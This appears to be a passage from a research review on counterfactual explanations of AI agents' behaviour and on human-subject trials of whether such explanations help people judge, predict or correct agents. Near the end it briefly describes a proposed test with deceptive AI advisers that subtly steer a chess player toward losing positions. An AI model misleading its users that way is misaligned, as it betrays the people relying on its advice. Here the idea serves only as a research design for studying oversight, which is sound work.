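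The studies disagree about whether a model can explain or predict its own behavior better than another model can. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, and found that the other model predicted its behavior as well as it predicted itself. However, the explanations came from models without special training, while the predictions were yes-or-no answers given after training. Either way, a user who can edit the prompt and rerun the model doesn't need to rely on the model's explanations or predictions of its own behavior. Rerunning is easy for a single answer but harder for an agent that has already taken fifty steps.

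### A test for long tasks

A convincing test of an agent's explanation would have to rerun the task from the decision in question:

1. Save the task at that point, including everything that affects what happens next.
2. Let the same agent continue several times with nothing changed.
3. Make only the change named in the explanation, and let the agent continue the same number of times.
4. Compare how often it takes the action claimed, and check the results without using the agent's own estimates.

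The unchanged runs are necessary because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out in criticising existing tests of explanations. Suppose the aquarium agent explains that it would have asked about residency if the surcharge had been on the ticket page. If it asks in eight runs out of ten with the page altered, but also in seven out of ten with the page unaltered, the results give its explanation little support. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) runs such a control twice for every player and day in its study of agents playing a social deduction game.

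Some changes are simple to make. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results and replays the task from there, which could test a claim that the agent relied on that document. The change is harder to make when an explanation names an earlier mistake, such as misreading a file. Correcting the agent's record of the file would not undo the edits it had since made because of the mistake. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that measuring the mistake's total effect means going back to before it happened, or changing both the record and its consequences.

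They also show that restoring a task exactly is harder than it looks. They tested 24 saved states from a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. Restored copies always agreed with each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. They would have missed the problem if they had only compared copies with each other or only checked the final score, which never differed.

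Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, have built most of such a test for failed tasks. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, where a program can check every refund to the cent. After a failure, another model picks one step and proposes a different action. The system restores the exact state before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, and the score is the difference in success rates:

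$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

*Y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, *aₜ* is the original action at step *t*, and *a′* is its replacement. On 62 failures averaging 66 steps, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis warn that replacing an action can fix a run even if that action was not the original cause of the failure.

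The same procedure could test an agent's account of its own choices, including its claims about what another action would have led to. But judging a single explanation would take more than five runs with the change and five without. If three of the ten runs were going to succeed regardless of the change, all three would fall in the altered group by chance one time in twelve.

The test would also need an environment that can be reset to its earlier state, and a real customer can't be made to forget a refund. Developers could run the test in a simulated workplace, where customers can be reset, and publish how often the agent's explanations held up. That figure would apply to real work only to the extent that the simulation resembled it.

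## Whether people judge agents better with the explanations

Researchers have tested seven of the methods described so far on people, mostly members of the public without AI training. The tasks ranged from spotting a broken agent to choosing a curling shot. Explanations helped most clearly when people only had to notice or describe something about an agent. They did not help when people had to choose an agent for a purpose or correct one. The curling trial was an exception, where a single well-explained shot helped beginners pick better shots by themselves.

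### Spotting a defect

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who were not experts in machine learning which of two Space Invaders agents had a malfunction. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship and needed 160 million steps of training to play well. The researchers made several attempts before finding a flaw that wasn't obvious. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets hid under the barriers for most of the game.

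Participants played the game for five minutes, watched each agent play one full game, and said which agent was faulty and what it couldn't see. They then studied 20 moments from those games. For each moment, they saw the original picture, an altered one in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently, and a picture highlighting the changes. They noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, and after the software summed up their notes in a chart, they answered the original questions again. Half the participants saw counterfactuals made by Olson's method, and the other half saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had done something else.

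| What people saw | Picked the faulty agent before | Picked it after | Named the exact flaw before | Named it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Similar real frames | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% may be due to chance (p = 0.14). But if practice or the chart had caused the first group's improvement, the second group should have improved too. The real frames often differed from the original picture in many ways at once, and some came from a game that had just restarted. Seventeen percent is also little better than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

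So the generated images were more useful than the real ones, even though Huber and colleagues later found that the agent seldom takes the action each generated image is meant to produce. This mattered little here because participants only had to notice that the ship never moved. The task was also easier than judging a strategy. Participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty, and they could find the fault without judging whether any particular move was wrong. Olson and colleagues had also adjusted a training weight for the faulty agent so that its counterfactuals would contain visible changes, which someone checking an unfamiliar agent might not know to do.

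### Predicting what an agent will do

Olson and colleagues chose not to ask people to predict an agent's moves. In an earlier study, people who used explanations to make such predictions had sometimes done worse than guessing, because game-playing agents can succeed in unintuitive ways. Frost and colleagues did ask people to make predictions and got similar results from two of their three groups.

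The participants, recruited on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each watched ten videos of an agent in a grid of four rooms. One group saw random videos from the room where the agent had trained. A second group saw videos from the same room that included the moments when the agent was most certain what to do. The third saw the counterfactual videos, in which an exploratory policy first moved the agent somewhere unfamiliar. All participants then saw the agent start in a room where it usually fails, and had to pick its real behaviour from three continuations. One of the two wrong continuations always reached the goal, and the other failed in a visibly different way.

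People who saw the counterfactual videos were right 36% of the time, compared with 15% for those who saw the moments of certainty and 4% for those who saw random videos. Guessing would give 33%, so the counterfactual videos seem to have prevented a mistake without teaching people much. The other two groups had only seen the agent do well, so they presumably chose the continuation in which it reached the goal. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Each group had only ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

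In a second task, 57 people predicted whether an agent would reach its goal from a given room. They were right 63% of the time after random videos, 64% after videos of the moments of certainty and 69% after counterfactual videos. These differences were not significant. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always predicted failure would have been right about 75% of the time, so all three groups were probably too optimistic.

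Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER's explanations in the game where an agent has to shoot a dragon. After attention checks, 63 people remained in the group that saw RACCER's explanations and 58 in the group that saw GANterfactual-RL's. For each of two agents, participants studied ten positions, each shown with the agent's move and two counterfactual states, one in which it would have shot and one in which it would have chopped down an obstacle. They then predicted the agent's moves in ten new positions without explanations.

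The RACCER group predicted 76% of the moves correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 71% (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one answer in 20. This supports the idea that counterfactual states should be ones the agent can reach. But the trial had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either kind of explanation helped. People might have predicted many of the moves from the rules alone, because the rules are simple. For example, anyone who understands them can guess that an agent with a clear line to the dragon will shoot.

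### Describing what an agent is after

Two trials tested whether people could identify an agent's goals, as a user would have to do with the CoastRunners boat.

Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. The first used the game's normal scoring, in which eating ghosts while they are blue earns the most. The second earned points only for power pills, and the third for every step it survived. For each agent, participants saw five situations and what the agent did in them. Two of the three groups could also move a slider that gradually turned each picture into its counterfactual. Participants then chose the objects that mattered most to the agent. They earned a point only if they chose the right object and no other, though they could also include Pacman without affecting their score. Someone who picked one of the five other objects at random would average 0.6 out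 of 3.

| What people saw | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.8 |
| Counterfactuals from Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the group without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the group with Olson's counterfactuals (p = 0.038), although many of GANterfactual-RL's pictures misrepresented the agents. The group's score of 1.65 was 55% of the maximum. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw the reward split by source reached 60%, but GANterfactual-RL doesn't require designers to divide up the reward before training.

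The benefit of Olson's counterfactuals is less certain. The researchers had expected them to mislead people, so they tested only whether people who saw them scored lower than people who saw no counterfactuals. The result (p = 0.953) gives no evidence that they scored lower, but it doesn't establish that they scored higher. The paper nevertheless treats the difference as evidence that even these counterfactuals help. Testing for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.1, which is not significant by the usual standard.

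Exclusions may also have favoured the GANterfactual-RL group. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, wrote nonsense or finished much too fast. This removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the group with Olson's counterfactuals and none from the group without any. The last group had no counterfactuals to look at, so it may have kept some careless participants whom the researchers would have excluded from the other groups.

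Amitai and colleagues used three simulated cars that earned different rewards for driving fast, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched four moments from each car's driving and answered questions such as whether it cared more about speed or about changing lanes. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw three kinds, each with a different car.

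| What people saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the car's own driving | 31% | – |
| COViz, which adds the path not taken | 42% | 40% |
| Bars showing expected reward by source | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and the bars together | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, people did significantly better at judging agents with COViz and the bars together than with either alone. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but practice can't explain the first study's result. The gain was largest for a car whose two strongest preferences, driving on the right and changing lanes, are easy to confuse.

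There is less evidence that COViz works by itself. Amitai and colleagues don't report a test of COViz against the plain videos. They describe COViz and the bars as each better than guessing, which is puzzling because a guess between two preferences should be right half the time, and only people given the combination clearly did better than that. The researchers also replaced the selected moments with ones sampled from the car's ordinary driving. With the less informative of these, people did worse than chance using every method except the combination.

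These trials suggest that non-experts can learn something about an agent's goals from counterfactuals, especially when they can also see where its expected reward comes from. But people chose the goal from a short list, and they were not asked whether the agent's behaviour was a good way to pursue it.

### Choosing or correcting an agent

Huber and colleagues then asked the same participants to choose, for each pair of Pacman agents, which one should play for them if they wanted a high score and which if they wanted to survive as long as possible. The participants could see the explanations again, along with their own descriptions of the agents. Neither kind of counterfactual led to better choices than no counterfactuals.

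The researchers' explanation is that choosing well requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score higher, but an aggressive agent can score higher by eating blue ghosts. Someone could therefore see correctly that an agent avoids ghosts and still wrongly expect it to score higher. A counterfactual state doesn't correct this mistake, because it doesn't show which strategy scores higher. Showing people how each agent's games usually ended might have helped more, but the researchers cropped the score out of the pictures because it would have given the answer away.

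That explanation fits Gajcin and Dusparic's result less well. One of their two agents kept costs down by taking long routes around walls, and the other finished quickly by chopping through them. Participants chose an agent for someone who wanted to keep costs down, and another for someone in a hurry. This takes little skill, but the RACCER group chose correctly only 53% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 59%, when guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant. The same participants had just predicted about three quarters of the agents' moves correctly. They may have struggled to choose between the agents because they had studied them one after the other, a single position at a time, and never saw both facing the same wall.

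In the trial of ACTER, Gajcin and Dusparic tested how well people could correct an agent. They showed 60 people ten car crashes. Half learned which earlier action could have been changed and what the car should have done instead, while the others learned only which action. Participants then watched nine new crashes without explanations and tried to identify the faulty action and say how to prevent each crash.

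| | Found the faulty action | Prevented the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Told what the car should have done | 42.6% | 17.0% |
| Told only which action to change | 42.2% | 18.5% |

With 30 people in each group, the difference in finding the faulty action was one answer out of 270. People who had seen the full counterfactuals still reported more confidence in their understanding. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex, because people had to follow several actions and their consequences instead of a single situation. Since everyone received some explanation, the trial can't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

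ACTER's explanations may still help a user who wants to know about one crash, because each is meant for the crash it describes, whereas the trial tested whether people could learn a general skill from ten of them. But a user deciding whether to trust the car tomorrow needs to generalise, and the explanations gave no extra help with that.

### Learning a strategy that isn't obvious

Silva and colleagues tested whether people could learn enough from a program's choice to make better choices themselves. Their 122 volunteers had almost no experience of curling, averaging 1.18 on a scale from 1 (never heard of it) to 5 (has played it). Everyone read a tutorial, watched a video and answered four questions about the game. All the groups did about equally well on the questions.

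They then studied the early position described above, with the program's chosen shot and its chance of winning. One group saw only this. A second also saw the pictures of slightly different shots that justify the choice. A third saw the same number of pictures, but the researchers had reversed the rule for choosing the features, so that the system picked the ones least useful for telling which shots were good.

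The test had four new positions with two possible shots each. Participants said which shot was better, or that both were equally good or equally bad, so random guessing would get an average of one position out of four right.

| What people saw | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| The chosen shot alone | 1.68 |
| The shot with well-chosen counterfactuals | 2.83 |
| The shot with poorly chosen counterfactuals | 1.61 |

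The last group's results rule out some simpler reasons for the benefit. If people had learned more just because they had more to read, or because any justification makes them think harder, the poorly chosen pictures should have helped too. They didn't, so the benefit came from which differences the pictures showed.

Participants could also explain their answers in writing. Among those who saw the good justification, 73% of the reasons mentioned protecting a rock or using one to protect another, compared with 38% for those who saw only the shot and 25% for those who saw the poor justification. The usual beginner's idea of placing a rock near the centre appeared in 8% of their reasons, compared with 28% and 32% in the other two groups. People gave reasons for fewer than 40% of their answers, so these figures may not represent everyone, but they suggest that participants who saw the good justification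 had understood the idea behind the shot.

Of the seven trials, this one comes closest to testing whether people can judge an unintuitive strategy. Beginners had to see why a less obvious shot could be better than one that finished nearer the centre, and many did. However, the researchers hand-picked the training position to illustrate an important idea, and the program's shot was a good one. All four test positions also offered a chance to hide one rock behind another, so if hiding was always the better choice, a person could have got full marks by learning that one rule.

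Nobody in the trial saw a bad shot with a convincing justification. If the program had misjudged the position, the system would have produced its pictures in the same way and presented the mistake as a lesson. Beginners might learn as quickly from bad justifications as from good ones. The trial also didn't test how long the lesson lasted or whether the method could teach experienced players.

Some evidence suggests that experts learn in a similar way. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by professional Go players. The players' decisions improved once they could see an AI's reasoning, but not when they could see only its moves. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes in how players trained may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that even professionals don't learn from a move like AlphaGo's move 37 just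 by seeing it.

### When some of the advice is bad

A trial can show whether explanations help people judge advice only if it includes advice they should reject. Chess seems well suited to such trials because strong programs can reliably identify bad moves, but recent chess trials have had other aims.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a trial in which people practised chess puzzles with an AI's help. After a wrong move, some saw a recommendation with an empty explanation ("This move is the most advantageous"), while others saw one that told them something new, such as that the move attacks the king and a rook at once. Participants knew the recommended move was best, so they had no reason to question it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI could step in only occasionally. Advice that took account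 of how a player was likely to continue worked better than recommending the objectively best move, especially for weak and average players. The experiment assumed that people follow the advice exactly, so it didn't test whether they could judge it. But it shows that a strong program's best move can be wrong for a beginner who won't know how to follow it up.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) found that even novices did not blindly follow an AI's advice in Diplomacy. Such caution is useful only if people reject bad advice more often than good advice. The paper also notes that other studies of explanations conflict, with some finding better decisions and others finding that people rely on explanations even when the explanations are wrong.

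The clearest trial with good and bad advice took place in a simulated intensive-care ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 doctors to treat six patients, played by a mannequin, with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change the doses. The researchers had made up the recommendations, four of them safe and two unsafe (far too high or far too low). The doctors knew that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

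Each recommendation came with four explanations. Two presented counterfactual outcomes by comparing doses. One described how much higher the AI rated its recommended dose than other doses, and the other showed the AI's prediction of how changing the dose would affect the patient's chance of dying. The remaining two listed the patient data and the training examples that had most influenced the AI.

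Doctors were asked whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the dose automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe doses rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a second opinion. Junior doctors asked for one much more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, doctors changed their minds only 5% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the explanations helped, because every doctor saw explanations with every recommendation.

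In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors fixated on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. Festor and colleagues also found that doctors didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often after seeing an unsafe dose. The doctors probably recognised the dose as wrong from their own training, which a non-expert couldn't have done.

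The trial also provides little evidence about advice that is odd but right. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* points out that sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer against which to score doctors, whereas most medical trials of explanations have used diagnoses that can be checked. Festor and colleagues therefore had to use extreme doses as their bad advice. They could not have used a surprising dose that was better for the patient as good advice, because nobody could have shown that it was better.

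### The trial that is missing

None of the trials reviewed here asked lay people to use counterfactuals to tell which odd strategies were justified. The bad suggestions in Buçinca and colleagues' exercise trial were popular answers, so they wouldn't have looked odd. The trials by Winikoff and by Chakraborti and colleagues included no system that was wrong.

A trial could fill this gap with simulated delivery robots, whose routes have known results. It might work as follows:

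1. Tell participants what they want from the robot, such as a fast delivery with few slips, and what a slip costs them.
2. Collect routes that look wrong to other beginners. Half should be justified. The rest should be mistakes, like a detour based on a false chance of slipping, or should serve another goal, like a detour past a charging bay.
3. Use an independent simulator to decide which routes are justified, so that the robot's own estimates don't settle the answer.
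4. Assign people at random to see no explanation, a counterfactual state, a counterfactual outcome, or a poorly chosen counterfactual like those in the curling trial. The explanations should use the robot's own figures even when these are wrong, as they would in real use.
5. Ask people to accept or reject each route, and to say whether the problem is a mistake or a different goal.

The trial would have to count two kinds of decision separately. A simple score is the difference between how often people accept justified and unjustified strategies:

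$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{justified}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{unjustified})$$

Suppose people without explanations accept half of the justified routes and half of the unjustified ones, so *D* is 0. With explanations, they accept 80% of the justified routes and 70% of the unjustified ones. *D* rises by only 10 percentage points, and people accept more unjustified routes than before. A trial that included only justified routes would show a 30-point improvement. For the intensive-care doctors, who let through 71% of safe doses and 17% of unsafe ones, *D* was 54 points.

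Such a trial would need more people than most of the seven earlier trials, which had between 10 and 63 people in a group. If everyone judged ten justified and ten unjustified routes, it would take about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise in *D*, and more if people differed much in ability. The researchers should also measure participants' skill in the task and their knowledge of AI separately, since the Pacman result suggests that understanding an agent doesn't make up for not understanding the game.

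A harder version would include an adviser that tries to mislead. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes chess games in which some of the AI advisers want the player to lose. Such an adviser can't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good until the opponent exploits it several moves later. With delivery robots, the misleading adviser could mention the dry floor but not the charging bay.

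## Whether people can use the explanations and whether the usual scores show it

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers more often judge a new method by scores that a computer can calculate, such as validity, proximity and sparsity. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanation and found that 36 (31%) included a user study. Only 21% tested a particular method on people, though later papers often quote this figure as the share with any user testing. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, only seven compared it with a rival in user tests.

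Later research suggests that the usual scores are poor predictors of what people think of an explanation. People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to how well they can use it.

### Whether people prefer the closest counterfactual

Most methods look for the counterfactual closest to the original case. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer that one. They showed 20 crowd workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two sets of changes that would have led to approval, and asked which set was more acceptable. People picked the closer set 63.81% of the time and the set that changed fewer features about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

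The 63.81% isn't a general rate of agreement, because the researchers used only pairs in which plain closeness favoured one option and a weighted version favoured the other. The weighted distance is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

where *xᵢ* is the original value of a feature, *x′ᵢ* is its new value, and *wᵢ* is how hard the feature is to change. Suppose one option raises an applicant's credit score by 0.3 of its range, and the other reduces the loan by 0.4 of its range. The first option is closer. But for someone who finds the credit score twice as hard to change as the loan, its distance is 0.6 and the second option is better.

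Choudhury and colleagues had set the weights themselves, and participants often disagreed with those weights. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan. When participants ranked the features by how willing they were to change them, one put credit score second and another put it last. In a follow-up with 41 people, the researchers estimated each person's weights and the largest change that person would accept in each feature. A model using both estimates predicted 84.37% of people's choices, but each user must first answer a series of questions.

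### Seven scores and 85 counterfactuals

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven computed scores with the opinions of 167 crowd workers. The 85 counterfactuals in the study explained predictions about whether a mushroom was poisonous, whether a patient had heart disease, and which obesity category a person belonged to. Each worker rated 12 of them on five questions, such as whether the explanation was plausible and had enough detail.

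Across all 85, only one score, the "trust score", had a statistically significant correlation with people's average rating. It measures how much closer the altered case is to examples of its new category than to examples of any other. The correlation was 0.31, so the score accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. Models trained on combinations of scores usually predicted ratings worse than guessing the average would have.

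The pattern also changed with the topic. For mushrooms, the scores for the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease there was no clear pattern. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, 1 was the most favourable answer on their rating scale and 4 the least. They don't mention reversing the scale, so people may have wanted the opposite.

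With 25 to 30 counterfactuals on each subject, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. But a score could replace a user study only if it correlated strongly with people's opinions, and there was little sign of that.

Computed scores are still needed to catch faults that people can't see. All 85 counterfactuals changed the model's prediction, but about half of the counterfactuals in the Pacman trial probably didn't change the agent's action.

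Asking people several questions about an explanation may not reveal much more than asking one, because people who like an explanation seem to give it good marks for most things. In Liedeker and colleagues' study, the answers to all five questions were so alike that a single underlying factor explained 74% of the variation. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, found a similar overlap when 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors of satisfaction were whether the changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted them to work. The other five ratings alone still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Only complexity was largely independent of the other ratings.

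### When a small change tells people little

A counterfactual can be very close to the original and still make no sense. Keane and colleagues give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is close to a house with two rooms but couldn't exist. They also show an artificial and a real counterfactual for a recording of brain activity. The artificial one was about ten times closer to the original but contained a spike unlike anything in the real recordings.

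A small change can also be realistic but uninformative. The delivery robot would have taken the corridor if the detour had been 18 steps long instead of 14. If the distance measure treats four extra steps as a smaller change than a drier floor, the explanation will cite the steps. That explanation is true and easy to picture, but it doesn't mention that the corridor is slippery.

A counterfactual with only one changed feature may not be enough for people. Keane and colleagues cite University of Ulm studies in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features much better than those with one. But this preference doesn't always reflect good judgement. Domnich and colleagues cite research in which people preferred explanations with several causes even when the additional causes weren't true.

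### Learning to feed aliens

Counterfactuals showing small changes did help people in the Alien Zoo, a game researchers at Bielefeld University designed to test such explanations on beginners. Players feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, so there are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible meals. A model determines how much the pack grows or shrinks after each of 12 meals. After every second meal, players see their recent choices, and some also see slightly different meals that would have produced a better result.

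Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, ran two versions with 45 people each. In the harder version, growth depended on three plants. Everyone without counterfactuals ended with two aliens, the minimum, while the packs of people who saw counterfactuals grew on average. In the easier version, growth depended on two plants, and some people learned without counterfactuals. Those who saw them still did better from the fifth meal onwards.

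The same researchers had already tested whether realistic counterfactuals worked better than close ones in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). They gave one group the better meal closest to their own and another group better meals taken only from the model's training data. They expected the second group to learn more, but the first group had larger packs after the last two meals. Players didn't know what aliens normally eat, so realism may not have helped them, while a meal close to their own was probably easier to compare. The result may hold only for people who are new to a task, since an experienced shogi player would notice an impossible position at once.

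*For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) reports a third experiment, with 161 people, that varied whether the feedback showed better or worse meals. People who saw only better meals did best, followed by those who saw one better and one worse meal each time. People who saw only worse meals did not do significantly better than those who saw no counterfactuals.

People can still learn from worse alternatives, as the curling beginners did. This matters for justifying strategies because an agent normally picks the option it values most, so all the alternatives it can offer are worse by its own estimates. The beginners were studying a good shot, and the worse ones showed what made it good. The Alien Zoo players were trying to improve poor choices of their own, and learning that one other meal was even worse gave them little idea where to look. Kuhl and colleagues similarly suggest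 that the feedback has to fit the person's task.

The most useful counterfactual for someone judging a strategy would be an alternative that really is better, because it would show that the strategy isn't justified. But it would usually have to come from a source other than the agent's own estimates, such as an independent simulator.

### Satisfied users and successful ones

In the Pacman trial, people who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals were the best at identifying the agents' goals, but those who saw none were the most satisfied. On a five-point scale, Huber and colleagues measured an average satisfaction of 3.77 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with those from Olson's method. After participants had chosen between agents, the averages were 3.75 and 3.14. Both differences were significant.

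GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals didn't make people more satisfied either. The researchers tested only whether this group was more satisfied than the group without counterfactuals, and got p = 0.996. A test in the other direction would have given about 0.004, so this group was probably less satisfied. A developer who went by satisfaction alone would therefore have dropped the explanations that helped people understand the agents best. A dislike of AI doesn't explain the result, because this group started with the most favourable attitude to AI of the three. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the pictures, and Huber and colleagues suspect that the extra effort of interpreting them also played a part.

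People can also rate one kind of explanation higher than another when it helps them no more. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people learn how an app predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some saw counterfactuals, for example that a woman would have been under the limit if she had weighed 80 kg instead of 75. Others saw causes, for example that a man was over the limit because he had drunk five units. When people later predicted the app's decisions without help, the counterfactual group did better than people who had seen no explanations, but no better than those who had seen causes. Yet people found counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy than causes.

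Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a simulated app for people with diabetes. Contrastive explanations made participants feel they understood the app better, but participants predicted its decisions no more accurately and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

In the Alien Zoo, players gave similar satisfaction ratings to close counterfactuals and realistic ones, and to better and worse meals, although their results differed. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) considers using language models to simulate human ratings. This would make ratings cheaper to collect, but they would still measure opinions rather than performance.

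### A single value or a range

Warren and colleagues found that people understood changes of category, such as a full or an empty stomach, more readily than changes in a quantity such as body weight. This is a problem for the delivery robot because its most useful explanation is a quantity, the threshold of 0.2. A single example would be less informative than the full range, because a user who hears that the robot would have taken the corridor at a 0.1 chance of slipping doesn't know what it would have done at 0.15.

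*Improving understanding and trust in AI* compared counterfactuals that gave a single value for each feature with ones that gave a range, in its house-price experiment with 236 people. The counterfactuals described houses that the AI would have valued at €50,000 less. Participants saw the AI's estimate and then made their own. Their estimates were significantly closer to the true prices with ranges than with no explanation, but the difference between single values and no explanation was not significant (p = 0.079).

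The paper concludes that ranges are better than the other types of explanation, but the differences between the types were not significant. It also treats the better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model. However, participants could see the AI's estimate when they made their own and may just have stayed closer to it. When they had to predict the AI's estimates for other houses, no group did better than the rest.

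In the last part, participants decided for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. People who had seen ranges chose the AI's estimate more often than people who had seen no explanations, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The AI tended to be more accurate than the participants, so relying on it more was probably sensible on average. But the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, and they say a study would have to do that to find out whether the extra trust was warranted.

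### From loans and aliens to strategies

The loan results depend on how difficult the changes are for a rejected applicant, who may have to make them. That concern hardly arises with strategies. Somebody judging the robot's detour isn't planning to dry the floor and only wants to know whether the detour was sensible, so a measure of how difficult the changes are for each person would be of little use to them. But users differ in how much they mind slipping, so it would still help to learn each person's priorities.

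Players of the feeding game are more like shogi beginners, because they start with no knowledge of the task. But each meal takes effect immediately, whereas a strategy's benefits may appear only many moves later. Players can also test their own ideas, which someone watching an agent usually can't do.

Most importantly, the model in the Alien Zoo can't be wrong about what the aliens need, because it determines how the pack grows. An earlier version of the first Alien Zoo paper, also called *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), left open whether players could recognise an objectively worse model. Testing this would better measure the skill a person needs when an agent's strategy looks odd.

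The gap between ratings and performance seems the most likely of these findings to apply to strategies, because it appeared with Pacman agents as well as in the feeding and drink-driving tasks.

### Measures that suit the purpose

The score *D*, the difference between how often people accept justified and unjustified strategies, is a convenient summary of a trial, but it ignores how common and how costly each kind of error is. The average benefit of an explanation to the user is

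$$\text{benefit} = \pi\, g\, \Delta A - (1-\pi)\, \ell\, \Delta U - c$$

Here π is the share of odd strategies that are justified, and Δ*A* and Δ*U* are the increases in how often people accept justified and unjustified ones. The user gains *g* by accepting a justified strategy instead of rejecting it and loses *ℓ* by accepting an unjustified one, and *c* is the loss from the time and effort the explanation takes.

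With a 0.3 chance of slipping, accepting the robot's detour gains the user 6 − 3 = 3 points. If the robot has misjudged a chance that is really 0.05, accepting the detour loses them 10.5 − 6 = 4.5 points. Suppose again that explanations raise acceptance by 30 percentage points for justified detours and by 20 for unjustified ones. If half the detours are justified, the benefit before counting time and effort is

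$$0.5 \times 3 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 4.5 \times 0.2 = 0$$

*D* has risen, but the user is no better off and has spent time reading the explanations. If three quarters of the detours were justified, the explanations would be worth 0.45 points a trip, not counting the reading time.

Software can easily record how long people take to answer, but a fast answer can come from carelessness, so time is informative only alongside accuracy. Kuhl and colleagues expected players with counterfactuals to speed up more as they learned than players without them, but both groups sped up by about the same amount.

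Effort is harder to observe, and researchers usually ask people to rate it, as in the trial of Agentic Path Maps. It would also help to make the explanations optional and count how often people open them, because people may stop reading explanations they find tiring, even ones that would have improved their decisions.
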